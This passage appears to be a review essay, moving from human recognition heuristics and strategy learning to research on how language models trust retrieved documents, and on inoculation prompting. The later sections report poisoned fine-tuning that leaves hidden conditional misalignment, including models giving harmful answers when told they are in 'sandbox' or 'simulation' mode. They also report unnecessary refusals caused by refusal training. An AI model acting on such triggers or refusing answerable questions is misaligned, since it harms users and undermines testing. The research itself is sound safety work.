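Goldstein and Gigerenzer also claim that people let recognition override everything else they know about the object. They taught 21 students that 9 of the 30 largest German cities have a major-league soccer team, and that cities with a team are larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. The students also learned that certain cities they had heard of have no team. They still judged those cities larger than ones they had not heard of in 273 of 296 cases.

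This is weaker evidence than it looks. Given what the students had learned, an unknown city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, so the soccer information alone gave it only a 56% chance of being the larger one. Recognition was right about 80% of the time for students like these. If the two cues are independent, someone who weighed both would still give the recognized city a 76% chance of being larger, and would make the same choices. Later studies have had mixed results. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) cites one in which additional knowledge affected the decisions of half the participants, even under conditions that favored the heuristic.

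People rely on recognition less when it is a poor guide. Pohl (2006) asked people which of two Swiss cities was larger and, using the same set of cities, which was farther from Interlaken, a town near the center of the country. Recognition had a validity of 0.86 for size but only 0.51 for distance. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, reliance on recognition was 89% for size and 54% for distance. The names were equally familiar in both tasks, so people must have considered whether recognition was relevant to the question. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) pooled 43 data sets and also found that people followed recognition more where it was more valid, with a correlation of 0.57.

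People can also reject the recognition cue in individual cases. In experiments by Oppenheimer, described in *The Simple Life*, most people judged a fictitious city to be larger than a small local one or a place like Chernobyl, which is famous for something other than its size. Pachur and colleagues reply that people who already know a town is small don't need a heuristic to judge its size. That defends the heuristic as a theory, but it also shows that people check for better information before relying on it.

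Checking whether to rely on a heuristic seems to take time. Pachur and Hertwig (2006) asked people which of two infectious diseases was more common, a question for which recognition is a fairly poor guide. People answered faster when they chose the disease they recognized than when they chose the other one, and they chose the recognized disease more often under time pressure.

People also have trouble discounting recognition that comes from an irrelevant source. Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed 16 Munich residents the names of American cities in the laboratory once a week for four weeks. By the fourth week, participants chose cities they had first heard of in the experiment over completely new ones 74% of the time. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The sample was small and the drop was barely statistically significant, but the preference for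 the familiar names was strong. It is apparently easier for people to tell that recognition is irrelevant to a question than that a particular name is familiar for the wrong reason.

### Learning which strategy pays

Pohl's participants could work out from the question that recognition wouldn't help. Often people can only find out from results. Rieskamp and Otto (2006) proposed that people learn to choose strategies in much the same way as they learn to choose actions, by repeating what has paid off. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, describes the theory. Each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), and a person chooses it with probability

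p(i) = q(i) / (sum of the expectancies of all strategies).

After each decision, the payoff is added to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it. Suppose take-the-best and a strategy that weighs all the cues both start at 100, and a success pays 10. After 80 successes with take-the-best, its expectancy is 900 and the person chooses it 90% of the time.

In Rieskamp and Otto's experiments, people made repeated choices with feedback, and the theory assigned an average probability of 0.74 to 0.79 to the choices they made. Rieskamp also applied the theory to an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), in which 24 people each made 180 choices between two companies' shares. For each choice, they could buy up to six cues at 1 penny each, and a correct choice earned 7 pence. Buying all six cues left a profit of at most 1 penny, whereas guessing without any cues earned 3.5 pence on average.

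Anyone who worked this out in advance would have bought very little information from the start. But at first, a strategy of weighing all the cues predicted people's choices better than take-the-best did. Take-the-best predicted them better only later, so people seem to have learned its advantage from experience. Rieskamp cautions that researchers can only infer strategies from behavior. Bröder and Newell add that the same data could come from people who always use one strategy but change how much evidence they require before deciding.

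Most people find a suitable strategy when a task is new. Bröder and Newell compared 11 experimental conditions that varied in how well take-the-best paid relative to weighing all the cues. The share of people using take-the-best correlated at 0.83 with its relative payoff. But in every condition, a substantial minority used the wrong strategy.

### Routines that outlast their usefulness

Bröder and Schiffer (2006) tested what happens when the payoffs change. People chose repeatedly among the shares of three companies, and each piece of information they looked up reduced their gain by 4%. Take-the-best paid better in one environment, and weighing all the cues paid better in the other. After 80 choices, half of the participants moved to the other environment for 80 more, and half of those got a hint that something had changed.

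Rieskamp reanalyzed the data by classifying each participant as using one of the two strategies. The table shows the results for the second half.

| Better strategy in the first half | Better strategy in the second half | People using the better strategy in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% |
| Weighing all cues | Weighing all cues | 70% |
| Weighing all cues | Take-the-best | 65% |
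| Take-the-best | Weighing all cues | 27% |

People who had learned to rely on a single cue mostly kept doing so after another strategy became better. According to Bröder and Newell, giving people a hint or moving them to a similar but different task helped only slightly.

The two analyses differ on which habit is harder to break. Bröder and Schiffer allowed for several ways of weighing the cues and found no switch to take-the-best in the third group. Bröder and Newell therefore describe weighing all the cues as the slightly more persistent routine, whereas Rieskamp's figures suggest the opposite. In both analyses, people adapted less well to a changed environment than to a new one.

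Rieskamp's explanation is that people who nearly always use one strategy rarely try the alternative, so they seldom see that it now works better. The alternative also has to outweigh the old strategy's many past successes. A simulation had to run about 100 choices past the end of the experiment before the better strategy became the more likely choice. Real participants adapted faster, and Rieskamp suggests this may be because they forget older payoffs. Forgetting would help here because it gives more weight to evidence from the current environment.

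The partner-following agent also kept using a failed strategy despite penalties, but its network had stopped learning, whereas these people were still learning slowly. Experience can thus make people worse at noticing a change, because they test the alternatives less often the more a heuristic has worked.

The theory has another limitation. It assumes that people learn which strategy works best on average, which can explain adaptation when all the problems are of the same kind, as *When to use which heuristic* notes. But a doctor may see a routine case and an unusual one within the same hour. The paper proposes that people learn to use a problem's features to predict how well each strategy will work. This resembles the earlier methods that train a model to infer from context which cues apply.

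### Where the cues come from

To use take-the-best, a person must already have a list of cues ranked by validity. Wallin and Gärdenfors (2000), in *Smart people who make simple heuristics work*, object that assuming such a list leaves out much of the difficulty. The datasets in the early tests came mostly from statistics textbooks, so somebody had already selected relevant cues. In their view, the important abilities are finding the right cues and choosing the right heuristic, and people may do both by reasoning about causes instead of counting successes.

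Learning to rank cues by validity can take a lot of data. Gigerenzer and Brighton discuss an experiment in which four cues had validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, and only 3 of 16 people looked them up in that order after 60 practice trials. They argue that the last two differ by one case in 100, so telling them apart would take at least 100 trials. It would take far more than that, because observed frequencies vary by chance. If the cues err independently, a difference of one percentage point takes about 17,000 trials to reach twice its standard error, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.75 takes over 500. Confusing two nearly equal cues does little harm, but if people can't learn the order, they probably aren't using take-the-best exactly as described.

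Experiments suggest that people use a different order anyway. Bröder and Newell report that, with enough practice in a simulated stock market, people searched for cues that combined high validity with frequent usefulness. Considering both can improve accuracy. If people guess when a cue doesn't distinguish between a pair, a cue that is right 95% of the time but distinguishes only 10% of pairs gives 54.5% correct answers, while one that is right 75% of the time and distinguishes 60% of pairs gives 65%.

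Someone who doesn't know which cues are most valid can also use the more cautious *confirmation rule* described by Gigerenzer and Brighton, which is to check cues until two favor the same object, then choose that object. Suppose three independent cues have validities of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.65, and all of them distinguish the objects. A person would be right 70% of the time by following a random cue, 80% by following the best cue, and 79% by using the confirmation rule. They report that a substantial proportion of people use this rule while a problem is new.

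According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, what people remember limits which heuristics they can use. A tennis fan who has heard of both players can't use recognition to predict the winner, and someone who knows nothing about either can't use take-the-best. Feedback and the structure of the environment then influence the choice among the remaining heuristics. Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that this explanation is far from complete. More than two decades after Wallin and Gärdenfors' criticism, Hertwig and colleagues still list how people learn the structure of their environment as one of the main challenges for the theory, though there has been progress on it.

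### Kind and wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call a learning environment *kind* if the setting where people learn something closely matches the setting where they use it, and *wicked* if it doesn't. In a wicked environment, people's experience may leave out cases that matter later, for instance, or include cases that no longer occur.

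A manager who hires only applicants who do well in an interview may conclude that interviews work if 80% of those hired turn out to be good employees. But if 80% of the rejected applicants would also have been good, the interview didn't help the manager choose better employees. More hiring will increase the manager's confidence without exposing the mistake, because the manager sees only how people who passed perform.

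The hospital records on asthma and pneumonia have a similar defect, because most of the asthmatic patients received intensive care. In Bröder and Schiffer's experiment, the first 80 choices were a kind environment for people whose payoffs stayed the same afterwards and a wicked one for people whose payoffs changed, but participants could not have known at the time which environment they were in.

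Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Kahneman was known for studying errors of intuitive judgment, and Klein for studying the successes of experts such as firefighters. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues.
- The expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

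Chess and firefighting largely meet these conditions. Picking individual stocks and making long-range political forecasts don't, because the outcomes are too unpredictable for people to learn reliable cues from experience. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, since people can feel just as sure when the conditions are missing.

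These two conditions concern how the expert acquired the intuition, so they need to be combined with Hogarth and colleagues' comparison when the expert moves somewhere new. A firefighter with 20 years of experience in wooden houses may have excellent intuitions about when a floor will collapse. But the cues could be different in a concrete high-rise, and the firefighter's record in houses would not show which cues still hold.

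## How well do language models judge which contextual cues to trust?

Like people, language models can be confidently wrong about which contextual cues to trust. They use documents in a prompt as evidence, and they may behave differently when a prompt resembles their training examples.

### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

Many AI systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before a language model answers. Sometimes a document contradicts what the model learned in training. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability m and the document with probability r, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model should follow whichever is more likely to be right, as with shape and color, so it should follow the document if r is greater than m. If r is 80%, the model should keep an answer that has a 95% chance of being right, but it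 should accept the document's account of an event that happened after its training ended.

The next table gives the accuracy of three policies for a model that has learned half the answers well (m = 95%) and the other half hardly at all (m = 5%).

| Documents that are right | Always follow the document | Always ignore it | Follow the likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 87.5% |
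| 30% | 30% | 50% | 62.5% |

A model trained to use either fixed policy loses accuracy in both rows. If every training document were correct, nothing would teach the model when to doubt one, as with the agent that followed its partner. A model trained only on false documents would learn to ignore useful ones. To match the last column, a model has to estimate both how likely its own answer is to be correct and how reliable the source is.

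In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured how documents affect the accuracy of six small open models on trivia questions. Llama 3 8B was right 71% of the time without a document and 89% with a correct one. It was right 36% of the time when the researchers replaced the answer in the document with a wrong one, and 58% when the document was irrelevant. If every document were either correct or altered to give a wrong answer, adding documents would help this model only if more than about two thirds of them were correct.

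### Which altered facts models accept

In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's acceptance of a passage depends on what it already knows. They first asked the model each question 32 times without a document. They called a fact "highly known" if the model was right at least 85% of the time, "weakly known" if it was right less than 30% of the time, and "unknown" if it was never right. Then they supplied a passage with an altered answer. For example, a passage about a 2006 census in an Iranian village might give the year as 1966 or 2106.

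When the model knew a fact well, it soon stopped accepting the altered answers as the changes got larger. When it knew a fact weakly or not at all, it accepted them more than 70% of the time, even when the changes were extreme. Relying on a document about an unfamiliar subject is usually sensible, because m is low. But a model can reject a reported census result from 2106 without knowing anything about the village, because that year is still in the future.

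### Debating whether a passage is reliable

Zhou, Wu and colleagues propose a method in which language models debate the passage:

1. A defender, which has the passage, argues for the answer in it.
2. A critic, which has only the question, argues for the answer the model gives without the passage.
3. A judge reads the debate over several rounds and decides whether the passage is reasonable.
4. If the judge accepts the passage, the system gives the passage's answer. Otherwise it gives the model's own answer if the model's confidence without the passage is at least 90%, and abstains if it is lower.

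Confidence here is the average probability the model assigns to the pieces of its answer. The confidence threshold is a fairly good test of whether a model knows a fact. In all five models tested, more than 88% of the answers above the threshold concerned highly known facts.

The table compares the debate with an ordinary prompt that contains the passage and four worked examples. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of passages that would have to be false for the debate to improve overall accuracy.

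| Model | Correct passage, ordinary → debate | Altered passage, ordinary → debate | Break-even share of false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% → 95.7% | 9.0% → 29.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% → 94.7% | 42.3% → 54.5% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% → 95.3% | 16.3% → 49.9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% → 91.0% | 43.0% → 47.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% → 95.0% | 9.7% → 28.4% | 17% |

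Half the passages in the test were false, which favors a skeptical method. In a collection where 5% were false, the ordinary prompt would be more accurate than the debate for all five models, although a developer might still prefer the debate if false answers did more harm than abstentions. Even in the test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored lower overall with the debate (69.8%) than with a simpler format in which several copies of the model proposed answers and criticized each other's (72.7%).

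The length of a debate also affects how skeptical the judge is. In an older format, where one debater starts from the passage's answer and the other from the model's own, GPT-4o scored 70% on correct passages and 57% on altered ones after one round. After five rounds, it scored 96% and 45%, which means the judge accepted more passages of both kinds.

### Confidence and refusals

There is good reason to measure confidence before the model gets the passage, as the debate method does. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) rewrote supporting passages to be plausible but wrong and gave them to three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On questions the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage, the misleading text often led to wrong answers with little sign of uncertainty. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B read that "Oliver Trump" had won the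 2024 US election, repeated the claim, and gave the false name a higher score than it had given its own answer. A rule that accepted a document whenever the model was confident after reading it would therefore accept many false ones.

A model's internal activity can be more informative than its stated confidence. Classifiers that Zhou, Medina and Chawla trained on this activity predicted wrong answers better than direct measures of uncertainty did. Liu and colleagues built a score that compares how much an answer draws on the document with how much it draws on the model's stored knowledge. This score distinguished correct documents from incorrect ones better than the model's stated confidence did.

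Irrelevant documents can cause a different problem by making a model overconfident in the answers it gives. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed. They compared confidence with accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two, where 0 is perfect. On one English dataset, the score was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.026 with one supporting document among nine irrelevant ones. The model could evidently find the useful document when there was one. When there was none, it also refused many questions that it could have answered from memory.

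Training a model to refuse can increase unnecessary refusals. R-tuning, which finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to reply that it doesn't know, had this effect in these experiments. In-context fine-tuning reduced unnecessary refusals. It includes both helpful and irrelevant documents in training, and the target is a refusal only when neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answer. These examples probably taught the model not to discard its own knowledge when a document is useless. But better refusals didn't always come with better calibration or higher overall accuracy.

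### Telling a model which source to trust

A developer can also add to the prompt a rule for resolving conflicts. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested such rules on 3,629 questions about recent events, using a true and a false passage for each. The ordinary prompt told the model to use both sources and give the answer it believed. The "Verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, base its answer mainly on the passage, and abstain if the passage was inadequate. The table shows results for events before the models' training data ended.

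| Model | False answers accepted from false passages, ordinary → Verify | Accuracy with true passages, ordinary → Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |

Asking the model to check made both kinds of error more common. A fluent false passage contains no contradiction to find, so the model accepted it and dropped an answer that had often been correct. With true passages, most of the lost answers became abstentions. GPT-5.1 made both errors on 186 of the 958 questions it had answered correctly with both passages under the ordinary prompt.

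The instruction to prioritize the passage seems to do more harm than the instruction to check it. On 902 questions about events after training, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. All five models accepted more false answers with this prompt than with either the ordinary prompt or Verify. The prompts differ in wording too, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effects of the two instructions.

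Another prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge first. For events before the end of training, this restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had replaced with false ones under Verify, and it changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point in every model. But the warning can't supply missing knowledge, and on the 902 questions about later events, o4-mini still accepted 75% of the false answers, compared with 82% under the ordinary prompt. Its accuracy with true passages on those questions fell by 2.5 points. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.1, was released in November 2025, so models from 2026 may handle these conflicts differently.

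Trusting a model's memory over its context can be a mistake even when the model has learned the right fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases where four open models gave an outdated answer although a suitable prompt could elicit the newer one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. A rule that always favored the model's first answer would have kept the outdated one. The study's automatic method for detecting such conflicts did little better than chance on new subjects.

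### Inoculation prompting

Prompts also influence a model's behavior when there is no factual question to settle. Developers *fine-tune* a model by training it further on examples of a task. If the examples combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one, the model usually learns both. *Inoculation prompting*, which two papers introduced in October 2025, adds to the training examples an instruction to display the unwanted trait. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the trait appears much less often than after ordinary fine-tuning.

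In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts didn't ask for either trait, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and capitals. After training with an instruction to speak Spanish, it answered in English but still often used capitals. After training with an instruction to capitalize, it still often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

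They also applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. An instruction describing the assistant as malicious nearly eliminated these answers for three training sets, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning.

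Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. In the simplest case, where a model chooses between two answers, a training step pushes it toward the answer in the training data in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gave that answer. Suppose the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time normally and 99% of the time when told to. The push toward Spanish is then 99 times as strong without the instruction as with it. The instruction to answer in Spanish doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still learns to use them.

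If this is right, instructions that elicit a trait more strongly before training should suppress it better afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four tests. One test used an unstable cue. Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training but tended to have low ones in the test. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher prevented most of the drop in accuracy that the cue would otherwise have caused.

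The explanation may be incomplete, because in a fifth case none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat on coding tests, yet training with them still reduced cheating. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. When the aim was to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, telling it in training to "behave as if" the user was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" they were.

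### Traits that return in familiar contexts

Inoculation can leave the trait in place but make it depend on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied inoculation and two other common remedies: mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, and training on harmless examples afterwards. They tested whether harmful behavior came back when the test prompts resembled the training examples. All three remedies could make a model look safe on standard questions while the behavior remained in other contexts.

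In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to cooking. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful. The training data linked fish with danger only in recipes, but the model extended the link to conversations where it made no sense.

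Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations gave a larger effect. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. Asking for answers in a code-like format raised the rate to 22% after training on 20% insecure code and to 25% after training on 90%. In a separate experiment, training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code lowered the rate with the code-like prompt to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. Later training can therefore remove most of the behavior, but a test without code-like prompts would miss what is left.

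The inoculation instruction can also bring the trait back. One training set combined harmless examples with personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models later claimed to be Hitler in 31% of the tests that used the training examples' format. Inoculation reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten models but clearly failed in one. When Dubiński and colleagues put the instruction back into the prompt, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time.

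This last result is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned that the instruction calls for the trait. A developer can avoid that exact instruction after training. The fishing questions are more worrying because users could ask them innocently, and a developer who didn't know about the recipes would be unlikely to test them.

### A new word for the training context

Ordinary words already have many associations, so one possible remedy is to use a cue that has none. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this with a new token, a unit of text that the model had never been trained on. During *midtraining*, a stage between general training and fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems. According to the documents, AI systems might behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the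 token, but behaved well outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every prompt.

Without the token, the model gave harmful answers to 21% of new questions on these subjects, compared with 49% for a model without the intervention. On other tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The content of the documents mattered, since documents that associated the token with harmless behavior, such as talking about baking, reduced the rates by only 9 and 13 percentage points on average. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better on advice and about as well on the other tests.

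The model also gave harmful answers when the prompt didn't use the token but described the model as being in a particular mode. The next table shows how often this happened.

| Mode in the prompt | Risky advice | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%, so the words alone didn't cause the behavior. "Sandbox" and "simulation" don't look like "quarantine", but they also suggest an isolated test environment, so the model generalized partly by meaning. The phrase "in … mode" may also have contributed, because all three prompts contained it. Testing an unrelated word in the same phrase would help separate the two explanations.

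More midtraining didn't reliably improve the results. In a separate series of models, the rate on advice was lowest (26%) with 300 million tokens of the special documents and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with more examples, the descriptions of bad behavior may have become more prominent than the condition attached to them.

### Identical questions with different tags

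A cue can also control whether a model uses a skill it already has. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an abstract from the 2026 ICLR conference, describes a model that was given the same questions under two formatting tags. Training on questions with either tag reduced its performance on questions with the other tag to zero. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives details of what appears to be the same experiment.

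Researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate a mixture of two behaviors on multiple-choice science questions. One behavior was to answer questions with tag A and refuse those with tag B, and the other was the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with tag A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with tag A, close to the original model's 65%, but fell from 40% to zero on questions with tag B.

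The model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed, since the questions were the same. Barzdukas and colleagues describe it as a mixture of fixed behaviors π_i with weights w_i:

π(y | x) = Σ w_i · π_i(y | x),

where x is the prompt and y the response. They prove that if training adjusts only the weights, the weight of every behavior that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks to zero. The reward depends only on the training questions, so a behavior can win even if it fails everywhere else, as moving right did in the coin game.

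The researchers deliberately built this failure into the model, so the experiment can't show how often it arises by itself. It does show that a model can improve on its training tasks while failing completely on equivalent ones. A version that used years instead of tags suggests that regular retraining might not help. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on tasks marked 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks left the model just as poor on 2027 ones.

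### Do models track meaning or resemblance?

Models respond partly to the meaning of a prompt, but also to wording that merely resembles their training prompts. The best evidence that meaning matters comes from Tan and colleagues, who compared an instruction saying that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors with a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. They also taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals. Using Alice's name in the prompt inoculated the model against capitals only after it had learned this association.

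However, models do not track only meaning, since an instruction with the opposite meaning can also trigger a trait. In the Hitler experiment, telling the inoculated models never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the trait back. Some unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the original instruction did too, although the rates varied widely between models. With a different inoculation instruction, the trait returned only with prompts very close to that instruction. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that, after reinforcement learning, telling a model it was not in the special mode often still produced harmful answers.

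The usual form of inoculation does little to teach a model the distinction. If every training example contains the instruction, the rules "show the trait when asked to" and "show the trait when these words appear" fit the data equally well, as shape and position did with the stars and moons.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added examples that separate the two rules. They assumed that a developer can identify a small set of clean examples, which have the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They paired these with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, including some that told the model to avoid it, and used the inoculation instruction for all other examples. The clean set was 5% of the data, but they repeated it until it made up 25% of training.

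Compared with ordinary inoculation, this method reduced the unwanted trait in all six experiments when the prompt didn't ask for it, and on average preserved more of the wanted trait. The improvement extended to types of prompt that hadn't appeared in training. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation instruction attached helped less, so the contrast between prompts must have contributed. The unwanted trait still appeared somewhat more often than in models trained entirely on clean examples.

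Other changes to training can reduce accidental triggers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself, instead of another model's, harmful answers under the inoculation instruction fell from about 22% to 12%. There were no harmful answers under a harmless variant of the instruction or one with the opposite meaning. But training on a model's own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B in a similar test. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the rate under the instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%, although some of that reduction also appeared when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the answers.

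Riché and colleagues replace the text cue with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter while the model learns the task, then remove it. The basic version left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting in the experiments that tested for them, but it preserved less of the wanted trait on average across all nine experiments. Versions that preserved more of that trait left more triggers.

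Clean examples are useful only if they don't contain the unwanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed examples with the trait into the clean ones, the trait appeared much more often under ordinary prompts. Mistakenly attaching the inoculation instruction to clean examples did little to increase the trait under those prompts. A developer who can't tell whether an example is clean should therefore inoculate it.
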